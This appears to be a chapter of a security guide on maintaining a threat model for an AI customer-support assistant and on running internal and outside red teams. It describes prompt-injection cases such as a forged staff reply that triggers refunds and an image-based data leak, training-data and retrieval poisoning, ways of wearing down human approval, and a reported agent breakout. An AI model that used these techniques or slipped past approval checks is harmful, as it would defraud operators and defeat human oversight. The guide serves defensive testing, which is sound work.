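A threat model goes out of date because people keep inventing attacks and the operator keeps changing the service. A small team can keep it current by reading about new attacks for two hours a week, keeping a short list of the changes that require a review of it, and rerunning saved attacks after each change.

### Where news of attacks comes from

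No source is both early and complete. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Source | What it tells a team | Usual delay | Main bias | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact with researchers | A weakness in this particular service | Days | Researchers test what interests them | Any operator they can reach |
| System cards | How a new model did in its developer's tests | None | The developer picks the tests | Anyone |
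| Developers' incident reports | What went wrong at a developer | Weeks or months | The developer picks what to disclose | Anyone |
| Vulnerability advisories | Which product has a flaw and which version fixes it | Often months | Hosted services may fix flaws without an advisory | Anyone |
| Sharing groups | Attacks that members are seeing | Hours to weeks | Members' own concerns | Members |
| Incident databases | Harm that has already happened elsewhere | Weeks to years | Only what someone noticed and reported | Anyone, for the public ones |
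| Papers and conference talks | How an attack works and how often | Months | Striking attacks, often on small or old models | Anyone |
| Government institutes | Guidance and large experiments | Months | Dangers to the public or the state | Anyone |
| Catalogue updates | A name for the attack and related cases | A month to two years | What contributors send in | Anyone |

Direct contact from a researcher is often the only way an operator hears about a weakness in its own service. The three model hosts in Moore's decoy experiment learned of their breaches from him. Researchers need to know whom to contact, so the operator should publish an address for security reports and make sure someone reads it.

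Developers publish a system card when they release a model. Anthropic's, for example, have included success rates for prompt injection. These rates help an operator choose between versions, but they don't measure how the model will behave with the operator's own tools. Developers also report on misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven such reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025. Judging by their titles, most are about influence campaigns and state-backed hackers, so they probably contain little about refund fraud.

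Developers are slower to report their own failures. After an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further breakouts. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says these disclosures often came weeks or months late, and some came only after independent researchers had found the breakouts.

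Advisories and conference talks usually come only after a fix. Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and the public learned of it in June. Nassi, Cohen and Yair told Google in February 2025 that text in calendar invitations could make the Gemini assistant misuse its tools, then presented the attack at the Black Hat conference in August.

Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS catalogue of attacks now comes out monthly and has begun issuing rapid reports on major incidents. The sixteen organisations they thank for contributing are mostly banks, security firms and other large companies, so attacks on small software businesses may take longer to appear in it.

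### Which sharing groups a small operator can join

Sharing groups let companies warn each other about attacks before anyone publishes them, but few of these groups suit the operator of the support assistant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says its members have exchanged jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities under an agreement from March 2025. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. An operator that rents a model from a member may benefit when that provider blocks an attack another member reported, but the operator won't see the report.

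MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme, launched in 2024, is easier to join. MITRE says that anyone can submit an incident and that trusted contributors receive anonymised data about other people's incidents. According to SecurityWeek, MITRE considers organisations for the trusted group after they submit, so an operator needs an incident of its own to be considered.

In the United States, companies in many industries share warnings through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. The government wants an AI-ISAC, but Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the government had no timeline for creating it. Nick Andersen of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said officials were still weighing several options. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a separate body with that name, run by an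 association of sharing organisations. The operator should ask for a recent sample of what members share before joining, because a launch announcement doesn't show that they are exchanging anything useful.

Existing groups may be a better choice. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes this case, but its publisher, IT-ISAC, has an obvious interest in the answer because it is itself an existing group, serving information technology companies. Other groups restrict themselves to one industry. Eight large telecoms and infrastructure companies founded a new ISAC for communications, according to *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative* (McCann, 2026).

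In July 2026 the White House opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI companies, security firms and critical infrastructure providers coordinate repairs. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, could not get the White House to name the companies. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle handles software flaws that AI systems discover. Attacks on language models are a separate subject, so the support assistant's operator would notice Gold Eagle mainly through more patches for its ordinary software.

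A 2015 US statute protects companies from some liability when they exchange threat information. It expires on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Unless Congress extends it, an operator that wants to share attack logs in the United States after that date should talk to a lawyer first.

### A weekly routine for a small team

Large companies can employ people to turn new research into attacks. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Tori Westerhoff describes how Microsoft's AI red team attacks products this way before release. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls in the same episode that the British government once told small businesses to build defences fit for a nation-state. They couldn't afford to, and he thinks they would have failed even with the money.

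A small team should instead name one reader, with a deputy for holidays, and give that person two hours a week, enough for twelve reports at ten minutes each. The reader follows the model provider's announcements, advisories for the software the service uses, the monthly changes to ATLAS and the operator's inbox for security reports, then spends the remaining time on papers and news. Most reports will go unread. If a report names the operator's supplier, the reader should open it at once.

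For each report, the reader asks four questions:

- Does the attack need access that our attackers have?
- Do we have the component it attacks?
- Does an existing control stop it?
- Can we reproduce it safely?

To answer the second question, the reader should ask which component of the service plays the same part as the one in the attack. For example, the attack through calendar invitations is relevant to the support assistant even though it has no calendar. An invitation is text that a stranger writes and an assistant reads, and the support assistant reads thousands of such texts a day.

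To answer the third question, someone has to inspect or test the control. EchoLeak got past several controls that each sounded adequate in a design document. A safe reproduction uses invented tenants, a payment system that moves no real money and web addresses that the operator owns.

The reader then records one or more of four outcomes. *Ignore* needs a written reason, such as "we don't fine-tune models", because that reason may stop being true. *Test* means the attack seems possible and someone will try it by a stated date. *Change the threat model* means adding a threat or revising its likelihood. *Change the service* means repairing something, which should sometimes happen before any test. For example, if the operator's model host announces a breach, an engineer should replace any exposed keys that day.

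### One report worked through

Suppose the reader reads about EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The attacker needed only to send an email, and anyone can email the support assistant. The operator doesn't use Copilot, but its tenants' staff read conversations on a web page. The engineer who built the page believes it removes outside links. She checks the code and finds that it does, but it still loads images.

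She sets up an invented tenant whose documents contain a unique phrase, then sends an email asking the model to put the phrase in an image address on the operator's own server. In this invented test, she makes 20 attempts and opens the conversation after each one. The phrase reaches the server seven times.

The team changes the page so that it never loads images from addresses in the model's text. It also adds the page and the employee's browser to the diagram, which had shown no route from a conversation to an outside server. The reading took ten minutes and the test took half a day. A reader who checked only whether the team used Copilot would have missed the leak.

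### What 250 poisoned documents mean for three kinds of operator

The implications of other reports depend on the operator. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned training documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that a chosen phrase triggers). Earlier studies had assumed the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison.

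Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and still wrote normally without it. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, so a large amount of clean data did not prevent the attack.

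Some summaries make the result sound broader than it is. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, though Shostack describes the range of model sizes as very wide. The backdoors planted in this first stage of training made models write gibberish or switch from English to German, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

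**An operator that rents a model** can't inspect the training data or guess the trigger, so it has no practical way to test for this attack. Nobody has shown that 250 web pages can make a rented assistant pay refunds, but the support assistant's operator could record the attack as a supplier threat and ask the provider how it filters its data. The refund limit and the tenant filter still apply if a backdoor causes a bad output. An alarm for gibberish replies would take little work to add, and it would catch the attack that Souly and colleagues demonstrated.

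An operator that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on the operator's own examples) has more reason to worry, because attackers may be able to write some of those examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

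Suppose the support assistant's operator fine-tuned it on a month of messages. At 20,000 a day, that is 600,000 messages, and an attacker could contribute 250 of them by sending 250 emails. In the experiment, however, Souly and colleagues wrote both the request and the reply in each poisoned example, while a customer writes only the request. The attacker would first have to get the assistant or an employee to give the reply he wanted. The operator can make this harder by checking replies before training on them and by limiting how many examples come from one sender, though an attacker can open many email accounts.

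The operator shouldn't assume that fewer than 250 poisoned examples are safe. That figure comes from models trained from scratch, but Souly and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples changed how a fine-tuned model treated chosen words.

**An operator that only retrieves documents** can ignore the figure, because retrieval doesn't change what the model has learned. Attacking retrieval takes far fewer documents, since the search puts their text directly into the prompt. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues reported that planting five texts per question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. For the support assistant, which uses retrieval as well as a rented model, one poisoned manual is a more urgent problem than 250 poisoned web pages.

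### Changes that should reopen the threat model

The operator's own changes can matter more than anything the reader finds. Six kinds of change should send the team back to the threat model:

| Change | Example for the support assistant | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces the version behind the same name | Every likelihood that depends on tests of the old version |
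| Tool | The assistant can now change delivery addresses | Each kind of text that could trigger the new action |
| Data source | The search now covers public product reviews | Who can write the new text, and every action it could influence |
| Class of customer | A pharmacy becomes a tenant | The list of unacceptable losses, since a false answer could now injure someone |
| Supplier | The router starts using a new model host | What the host can read, keep or alter |
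| Incident | A tenant finds a refund that nobody can explain | The assumption that failed, and everywhere else the team relied on it |

The team needs to revise only the parts that the change affects. For the delivery-address tool, it would consider what each of the seven kinds of text that reach the model could cause it to do with the new action. An hour might be enough to notice that a stranger could redirect another customer's $180 coat to himself. The refund limit would not stop him, because no refund takes place.

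A new model version can change how well the service resists attack, as Kurakin and colleagues found with Gemini. The operator should therefore ask for a version that stays fixed until a stated date, and record the version with every prompt in the logs.

An incident at another company can also be a reason to review the threat model. MITRE (2024) recommends sharing details of the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The same details are worth recording for internal incidents. The means of detection is especially useful to record, because if a tenant's complaint was the only warning, the operator may have missed cases in which nobody complained.

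After any change to the service, the person who reads attack reports should check the list of ignored reports for reasons that no longer hold. For example, an operator that starts fine-tuning models can no longer ignore reports about poisoned training examples on the grounds that it doesn't fine-tune. The team should also review the whole threat model about twice a year, since several small changes can together create an attack path that none seemed to create alone.

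### Turning a confirmed attack into a repeatable test

When an attack works, the team should save it before the logs disappear. The team can use the threat snapshot format described earlier, adding the model version, the settings, the date and the report that suggested the attack.

Splitting the attack into two tests is often useful. For the image leak, one test gives the staff page a stored answer containing an image address, then checks that no request reaches the operator's server. This test doesn't involve the model, so one run is normally enough, and the operator can repeat it automatically whenever an engineer changes the page.

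The other test sends the original email to the model and counts how often the model writes the secret into an address. The team should run this test after changing the model or its instructions, even though the page now blocks the leak. If the rate rises from 35% to 80% with a new version, other parts of the service that use the model's text may also be at greater risk.

Tests of the model need many runs because an attack may work only occasionally. If an attack works one time in twenty, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Running 40 saved attacks 59 times each takes 2,360 calls for each new version, or about $47 at a hypothetical price of two cents a call. An engineer's time to investigate the failures would probably cost more.

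Each saved attack should include several wordings of the same technique, because a filter that recognizes only one email will pass a test that uses only that email. The team should withhold a few of the wordings from the people who build the defences. The set should also include a legitimate message. For the image leak, that could be a customer's photograph of a torn coat, which staff still need to see once the leak is fixed.

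Even a varied set contains only attacks that the team already knows, and *The Attacker Moves Second* shows that a good score against old attacks can mean little. So when every saved attack fails against a new version, someone still needs to try rewriting them to get past its defences.

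## What an internal AI red team does and what it costs

An internal red team consists of the operator's own staff. A large company can have dozens of people red teaming full-time, while the company behind the support assistant might assign two people to it for one week each quarter.

### One exercise from start to finish

The following exercise is invented. The operator's security engineer starts with the threat model's ranked list and picks two threats she can test in a week, the wrongful refund and the planted note about missing parcels. She leaves out tampering by the router, although it ranks higher, because another company owns the router and hasn't given permission to attack it.

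For the refund, she takes the goal and the attacker's access from the threat snapshot. She then sets equally specific limits. She may attack only an invented tenant, whose payment system moves no real money. She must stop on Thursday evening, and she must phone the head of engineering at once if a real customer's data appears. Google says its AI red team has few constraints on its targets but strict rules of engagement.

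On Monday the tester sends the assistant a few valid refund requests, the kind of quick check that Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* describes as a smoke test. If the assistant refuses these too, she can't learn anything about its defences from a failed attack.

On Tuesday she writes attacks by hand and changes them after each refusal. Asking outright for a refund on a 70-day-old coat fails, and so does the invented loyalty scheme. Then, below her message, she pastes a forged reply from the shop in which someone called Anna agrees to extend the return period. With the forged reply, the assistant requests the refund in 3 of 12 attempts. She thought of this because she knew the prompt builder doesn't mark which parts of an email the tenant's staff wrote.

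On Wednesday she automates the trick. A script produces 200 versions, varying the wording, language and customer order, and sends each one five times. Code checks all 1,000 outputs for a refund request and flags 143. She reads those and discards 23 because an error in the script dated their orders inside the return period. The remaining 120 all exploit the same weakness, so she records one finding. She repeats the simplest version from a fresh start and confirms that the test payment system pays out.

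The planted note fails in all 40 of Thursday's attempts. She records the number of attempts and the wording, because a later tester may do better.

On Friday she gives the refund finding to the engineer who owns the tool service, along with the simplest email that works, the 12% success rate and an estimate of the loss. They agree that the tool service will check the order date, and they set a deadline for the fix.

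Two weeks later she sends the 1,000 emails again. Many of them still get the model to request a payment, but the tool service refuses every request. She then attacks the new check and finds that when a customer exchanges a coat for another size, the shop creates a new order with a new date, which makes an old purchase refundable again. She sends the finding back to its owner.

### Microsoft's account of 100 products

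Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The paper sorts these products into models, which typically run on a cloud endpoint, and systems, which build models into copilots, plugins and other applications. In 2021 the team concentrated on application security. It has since put more effort into testing for harmful content, but it still tests for data theft, leaked credentials and ways for an attacker to run code.

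The team describes every attack using the same parts. The *system* is the product under test, and the *actor* is the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or a user with no bad intentions. *Tactics* and *techniques* have the same meanings as in MITRE ATLAS, and the *procedure* lists the steps for repeating the attack. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows.

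For the refund finding, the actor is a dishonest customer, the technique is prompt injection, and the procedure is the forged reply from Anna. The weakness is a prompt that mixes the shop's words with the customer's, and the impact is a loss of $180. Listing the weakness separately is useful because the date check prevents this loss without fixing it, so a forged reply might still get the assistant to promise a discount.

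Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the work. The last column applies each one to the support assistant.

| Lesson | Example from Microsoft's work | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the system can do and where people use it | A small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need tests with encoded attacks | Start with refunds and tenants' documents, where failures cost most |
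| Simple attacks often work | A model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when testers wrote them on an image | Try a forged staff reply before anything mathematical |
| Red teaming isn't benchmarking | Testers joined a model to speech software to see whether it could run scams by voice | Look for losses that no stored set of prompts covers |
| Automation widens coverage | A tool generates and scores many versions of an attack | Have a person find the trick and a script vary it |
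| People remain essential | Testers played users in distress | Ask a support worker to judge replies to upset customers |
| Unfair or harmful content is common and hard to measure | Testers generated 50 images for each prompt about people at work and labelled the genders by hand | Send the same complaint in good and poor English and compare the replies |
| Language models worsen old security risks and add new ones | An outdated video component exposed a service's internal resources | Test the attachment parser as well as the model |
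| The work never ends | The team attacked and helped to repair the Phi-3 models over several rounds | Make fraud cost more than it pays |

The second lesson is partly a criticism of academic research, where many published attacks use gradients, which are calculations through the model's internals that show how to change an input to get a chosen output. Computing them takes a lot of processing power and usually requires full access to the model. Microsoft's testers often did as well or better with attacks they wrote by hand, including long ones. In one operation, they used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran it to extract private user data.

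### An old flaw in a new product

In one of Microsoft's cases, a service that used generative AI to process videos was running an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program for handling video. The testers scanned the services behind the application, then uploaded a malicious playlist file, a type of file that normally tells a video program where to fetch the pieces of a video. The responses could reveal details of internal resources that no outside user should reach.

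Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, because the attacker gets a server to send requests that he couldn't send himself. The testers didn't have to fool the model. The service's owners updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

Checking a version number in a list of software could have revealed this flaw before anyone wrote a prompt. The support assistant's attachment parser is exposed to a similar risk because it opens files from anyone with an email address. A tester who spends the whole week on the wording of emails would not test the parser at all.

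The Microsoft paper is a team's description of its own work. It doesn't compare these products with similar ones tested differently, or report how many serious flaws the team found and missed. The cases show that the attacks are possible, but they can't show that following the eight lessons leads to fewer incidents.

### What Microsoft has reported since

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before. The company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The central team evidently attacks a small share of what Microsoft releases, although the two periods overlap only partly and one operation can cover several products. Product teams test the rest themselves.

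Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, draws on 12 months of tests on agents already in use. The testers succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. They wore people down with requests, manipulated the system's decision about when to ask, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, nobody had to click on anything after starting the agent. The post describes frequencies in words such as "very high" instead of counts, so readers can't tell how often the testers failed.

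This matters for the support assistant because refunds above $200 need a person's approval. If an employee approves 60 genuine requests before lunch, she may approve the next one without reading it. The red team has to include the employee and her screen in the exercise to test that control. An automated test that counts every request for approval as a successful defence would miss the problem.

### Skills, team sizes and salaries

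A team's membership affects what it looks for. At Microsoft, security engineers work alongside experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, and the team speaks 17 languages, according to its founder in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*. NVIDIA's team combines offensive security professionals with data scientists and approaches AI systems from an information security perspective. NVIDIA says one of the most serious problems the team keeps finding is software that runs code written by a language model through functions such as *exec* or *eval*, which can give an attacker control of the computer.

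Salesforce's testers belong to its Responsible AI & Technology team, and they worry as much about bad answers to honest users as about attackers. In one of their examples, someone asks a marketing tool to find likely sneaker buyers, and the tool assigns the buyers an age or gender instead of using what they viewed and bought. A security team looking for data theft could easily miss this problem.

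Google divides the work between two teams, according to its filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Its AI Red Team imitates real attackers, and its Content Adversarial Red Team looks for weaknesses before products launch. The AI Red Team sometimes relies on Google's general red team to gain the inside access an attack needs. The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026) says the content team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. That number isn't comparable with Microsoft's 100 operations, because an exercise could take an afternoon and an operation several weeks.

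None of these accounts gives a headcount. The Microsoft paper has 26 authors, but they include executives who don't test products full-time. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) has more direct figures, from interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. Those employed by technology companies reported teams of 8 to 50 people. The person who reported 50 also described a group of four that checks assigned keywords, so people probably count different things as a red team.

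Few employers publish what they pay red teamers, so a budget has to start from pay in a broader occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage for information security analysts at about $125,000 in May 2024. Benefits and payroll taxes add roughly 40% for a typical private employer, which brings the cost to about $175,000 a year per person. A team of five would cost about $875,000 a year before software. The real figure is likely to be higher, since people who know both security and machine learning are scarce.

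### What automation does and what it leaves to people

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) is Microsoft's free framework for automating attacks. A tester supplies a goal and some starting prompts. Converters then rewrite each prompt, for instance by translating or encoding it. PyRIT sends the result to the target, and a scorer evaluates the reply. More complex strategies use the reply to choose the next attempt. Crescendo starts with a harmless question and escalates over several turns, while PAIR and TAP use a second model to rewrite prompts that failed.

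In the refund exercise, PyRIT could have replaced the script that varied Anna's forged reply. The scorer could be a few lines of code, because a refund request is either in the output or not. Judging whether a reply misleads a customer about her warranty is harder. PyRIT can use another model as the judge, but Microsoft says its researchers found significant gaps in the validity of such judgements and of common red-teaming measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

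Even with automation, people also have to decide which losses matter and how an attack might pass through several components. Salesforce divides the work similarly. Its "fuzzing" tests generate random variations of attacks that have already worked for people and check whether the model resists them. This finds more versions of known attacks, but people still have to supply the original ones.

Microsoft released a second tool, RAMPART, in May 2026. Engineers write RAMPART tests while building an agent and run them alongside their ordinary software tests, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development* (2026). PyRIT is mainly for security researchers exploring a finished system. An operator could use PyRIT to study the forged reply, then use RAMPART to check after every change to the assistant that the tool service still refuses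 the payment.

Ren and colleagues report that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but avoided relying on the available ones, which they said were inaccurate or didn't fit their needs. These interviews predate the newest tools. One tester used ChatGPT for a narrower task, rewriting a single piece of misinformation in many forms, and his whole team adopted the method.

The newest tools use AI agents that plan attacks and learn from their failures. Public figures from 2026 give more information about the price of these tools than about the cost of finding a real weakness with them. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools and six commercial ones. Promptfoo, an open-source tool that OpenAI now owns, is free for up to 10,000 probes a month. Enkrypt AI, the only commercial supplier in the comparison that publishes its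 prices, charges $149 or $1,499 a month for its paid plans. The comparison includes no test results, so it can't show which tool finds more weaknesses.

An operator can estimate the rest. Kurakin and colleagues' 16 cooperating agents made up to 320 attempts per scenario, so five refund scenarios would take up to 1,600. At invented prices of two cents per attempt for the assistant's replies and 50 cents for the attacking agents' computing, the attacks would cost $832. If the agents flagged 100 possible successes and an engineer spent ten minutes on each at $100 an hour, checking would cost about $1,670, twice as much as the attacks. A scorer that raised fewer false alarms would therefore save more than a cheaper model.

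### What insiders do well

Knowing the system saves time. In many of Microsoft's most damaging attacks on agents, the testers first had to extract details such as tool names. The support assistant's security engineer can read those names in the code and use her week for the attack itself. She should still check whether an outsider could obtain them, since Microsoft's testers often got such details just by asking the agent.

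Insiders can also remove one defence at a time. When Microsoft's developers evaluated MAI-Image-1, an image generator, they first tested it with the safety filters off, then turned the filters on, studied what still got through and added more detectors. A customer who sees only the finished product can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack. The testing also showed that a stricter setting for pictures of children blocked some harmless images.

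An internal team can start testing within hours of a new model version and retest as soon as an engineer finishes a repair. It can also attack a prototype while the design is still easy to change, but companies often start later. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. At that stage, fixing a flaw in the basic design could delay the launch.

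### What insiders miss

People who know how a system works tend to share its designers' assumptions. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how a model was trained look for the faults that training suggests and become less creative. This is one outsider's opinion, but it is plausible. For example, if the support assistant's security engineer helped build the tenant filter, she may not spend a day trying to get past it.

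An internal team is also limited by its expertise. The founder of Microsoft's team recalls that its methods and tools suddenly stopped working when it first got access to GPT-4. Adding specialists doesn't always solve the problem. A company building a therapy assistant brought in psychologists, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed people when an AI system sent them. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft now supplements its own staff with an alliance of universities and regional experts.

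Deadlines may harm red teaming more than ignorance does. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up told Ren and colleagues that poor early results brought heavy pressure, because the product had to meet Apple's standards for release. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. An employee at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would probably go after the worst.

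Outside testers feel this pressure too. The two people who described managers wanting the defenders to win both worked for contractors. One said his boss hinted at it on the fifth day of testing. The other's team had broken into the back end of a weather system, and the defenders couldn't repair the flaw. These are the recollections of a few people, recruited partly through one another's contacts, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience. These accounts show that such pressure exists but not how common it is.

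An operator can reduce it by deciding in advance what will delay a release. For the support assistant, the rule might be that if the red team finds a flaw that could show one tenant's documents to another, the launch stops until someone repairs it or the chief executive accepts the risk in writing. The red team should also report to someone who doesn't own the launch date. In a company of 30 people, that may have to be the chief executive.

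### A part-time version for a small company

A small operator doesn't need a full-time team, but it does need dates in the calendar. Otherwise the security engineer will postpone testing whenever something more urgent comes up, as it does most weeks. The support assistant's operator could pair her with a product manager who has answered customers' emails, and give them this schedule every quarter:

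| When | Work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Both choose two threats and write the goals and limits | 1 |
| Tuesday to Thursday | The security engineer attacks full-time, and the product manager joins for half of each day | 4.5 |
| Friday | The security engineer confirms the findings and goes through them with the owners | 1.5 |
| Two weeks later | The security engineer retests the repairs | 1 |

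That makes eight person-days a quarter, or 32 a year. Two more days before each of three large releases bring the total to 38. An employee who costs $175,000 a year and works 220 days costs about $800 a day, so the programme would cost roughly $30,000 a year, plus perhaps a few hundred dollars for model calls. This estimate doesn't include the time engineers spend on repairs. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives a range of $25,000 to $200,000 for buying a single test.

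The product manager is on the team because she knows what customers write and how a wrong answer can hurt a tenant. She may notice that a polite reply has promised a replacement the tenant no longer stocks, while the security engineer sees nothing wrong. Neither should test a part she designed. Once a year, they could borrow Salesforce's idea of an employee hackathon, giving ten colleagues two hours to look for failures and a small prize for the strangest one.

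Each exercise covers only two threats, so the operator will test eight a year and leave others untested. No study has shown that 38 days is enough for a service of this size. If the pair keep finding serious weaknesses on the first afternoon of an exercise, they need more time, and probably also someone to fix those weaknesses.

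## When to bring in outside testers, and which kind

The support assistant's two part-time testers cost its operator about $30,000 a year. A single outside test could cost more, so the operator should first decide what it expects outsiders to find that its own staff would miss. An outside tester is anyone the operator doesn't employ who attacks the service with permission, such as a security firm, a university group or an entrant in a public contest.

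### The case for outsiders

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four aims for this work: discovering new risks, finding ways round existing defences, adding expertise and getting an independent assessment. Testers got past DALL-E's filters against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. Scientists later helped OpenAI judge how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments.

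A tester's independence matters most when people outside the operator have to trust the result. If the operator's own engineer tells a tenant that its documents are safe, the tenant has reason to doubt that she was free to say otherwise. Hiring an outsider reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the operator still chooses and pays the tester. Gray Swan (2026), which tests models for AI companies, says that it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control over them, unlike its private evaluations for AI labs. It still publishes results about companies that are also its customers.

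Some useful skills are also hard to recruit, because few companies would think to interview the people who have them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

The best argument for outside testers is that a team can't list the assumptions all its members share, and giving the same people more hours doesn't help much. For example, everyone at the support assistant's operator may assume that each mailbox belongs to one tenant. A contractor who once saw two shops share a mailbox after a merger might test that case early on.

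Even Microsoft, which has a large internal team, announced an External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. The alliance funds 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's own tests. Siva Kumar, who leads the internal team, writes that outside expertise is essential in many cases because many of the highest-risk failures depend on a language, region or field that no single team can cover.

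Both companies describe programmes they chose to run, and neither reports how many serious weaknesses outsiders found that its staff had missed. Their spending shows that they believe in outside testing, but a count would be stronger evidence that it works.

### The case for insiders

Insiders already know the system, can test a new model version the evening it arrives, and don't have to show the system's weaknesses to anyone else. OpenAI's GPT-Red, an automated attacker kept for internal use, illustrates these advantages. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it against a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. GPT-Red practised on OpenAI's earlier models and could often see their token probabilities, which outsiders rarely can.

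OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a copy of the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the system succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for the human contestants. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An outsider without the simulation would have had to practise on the real machine, where someone might have noticed.

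Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. One of OpenAI's own examples, fake chain-of-thought, supports the warning. In this attack, planted text imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model accepts the attacker's conclusion. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering it as a novel class of attack, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes contest entrants using what looks like the same trick in the spring of 2025, well before the six months in which OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red's precursors. GPT-Red may have found the trick independently, but a company that followed only its own tests would have learned of it later than the contestants did. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party testers.

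Confidentiality is another reason to test internally. Ahmad and colleagues note that revealing a little-known jailbreak can help people who want to misuse the model, and that early access may give testers with outside research or business interests an unfair head start. For example, a consultant who learns how the support assistant separates its tenants may later work for a competitor.

Outsiders also need time to learn the system, as Bishop Fox's *Red Teaming Explained* acknowledges even though the company sells tests. If a contractor spends two days of a five-day test working out how tenants, orders and refunds fit together, 40% of the fee pays for learning what the operator's staff already know.

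The arguments for internal and outside testing largely concern different jobs, so many companies do both. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that internal teams set the first priorities because they know what the model can do, and that outsiders then refine or widen them. Bishop Fox describes companies that test internally through the year and pay for one deep outside test annually. For the support assistant, the security engineer would look for the obvious ways to get a wrongful refund before the company pays outside testers to look for the others.

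### How much to show an outside tester

Ahmad and colleagues say the version that testers receive should depend on what the test is meant to find out. Testing a model before its developers add safety measures shows what it can do, but the results may be out of date by the time the product is ready. Testing the finished system shows which attacks get past its defences.

An operator that rents its model can choose how much to tell outside testers about its system. A tester who sees only what a customer sees can show that a stranger could cause a loss, but a tester who fails may just have run out of time. A tester who has the system map, the standing instructions and a list of the model's tools can search much faster, but someone then has to work out whether a real attacker could have learned the same things.

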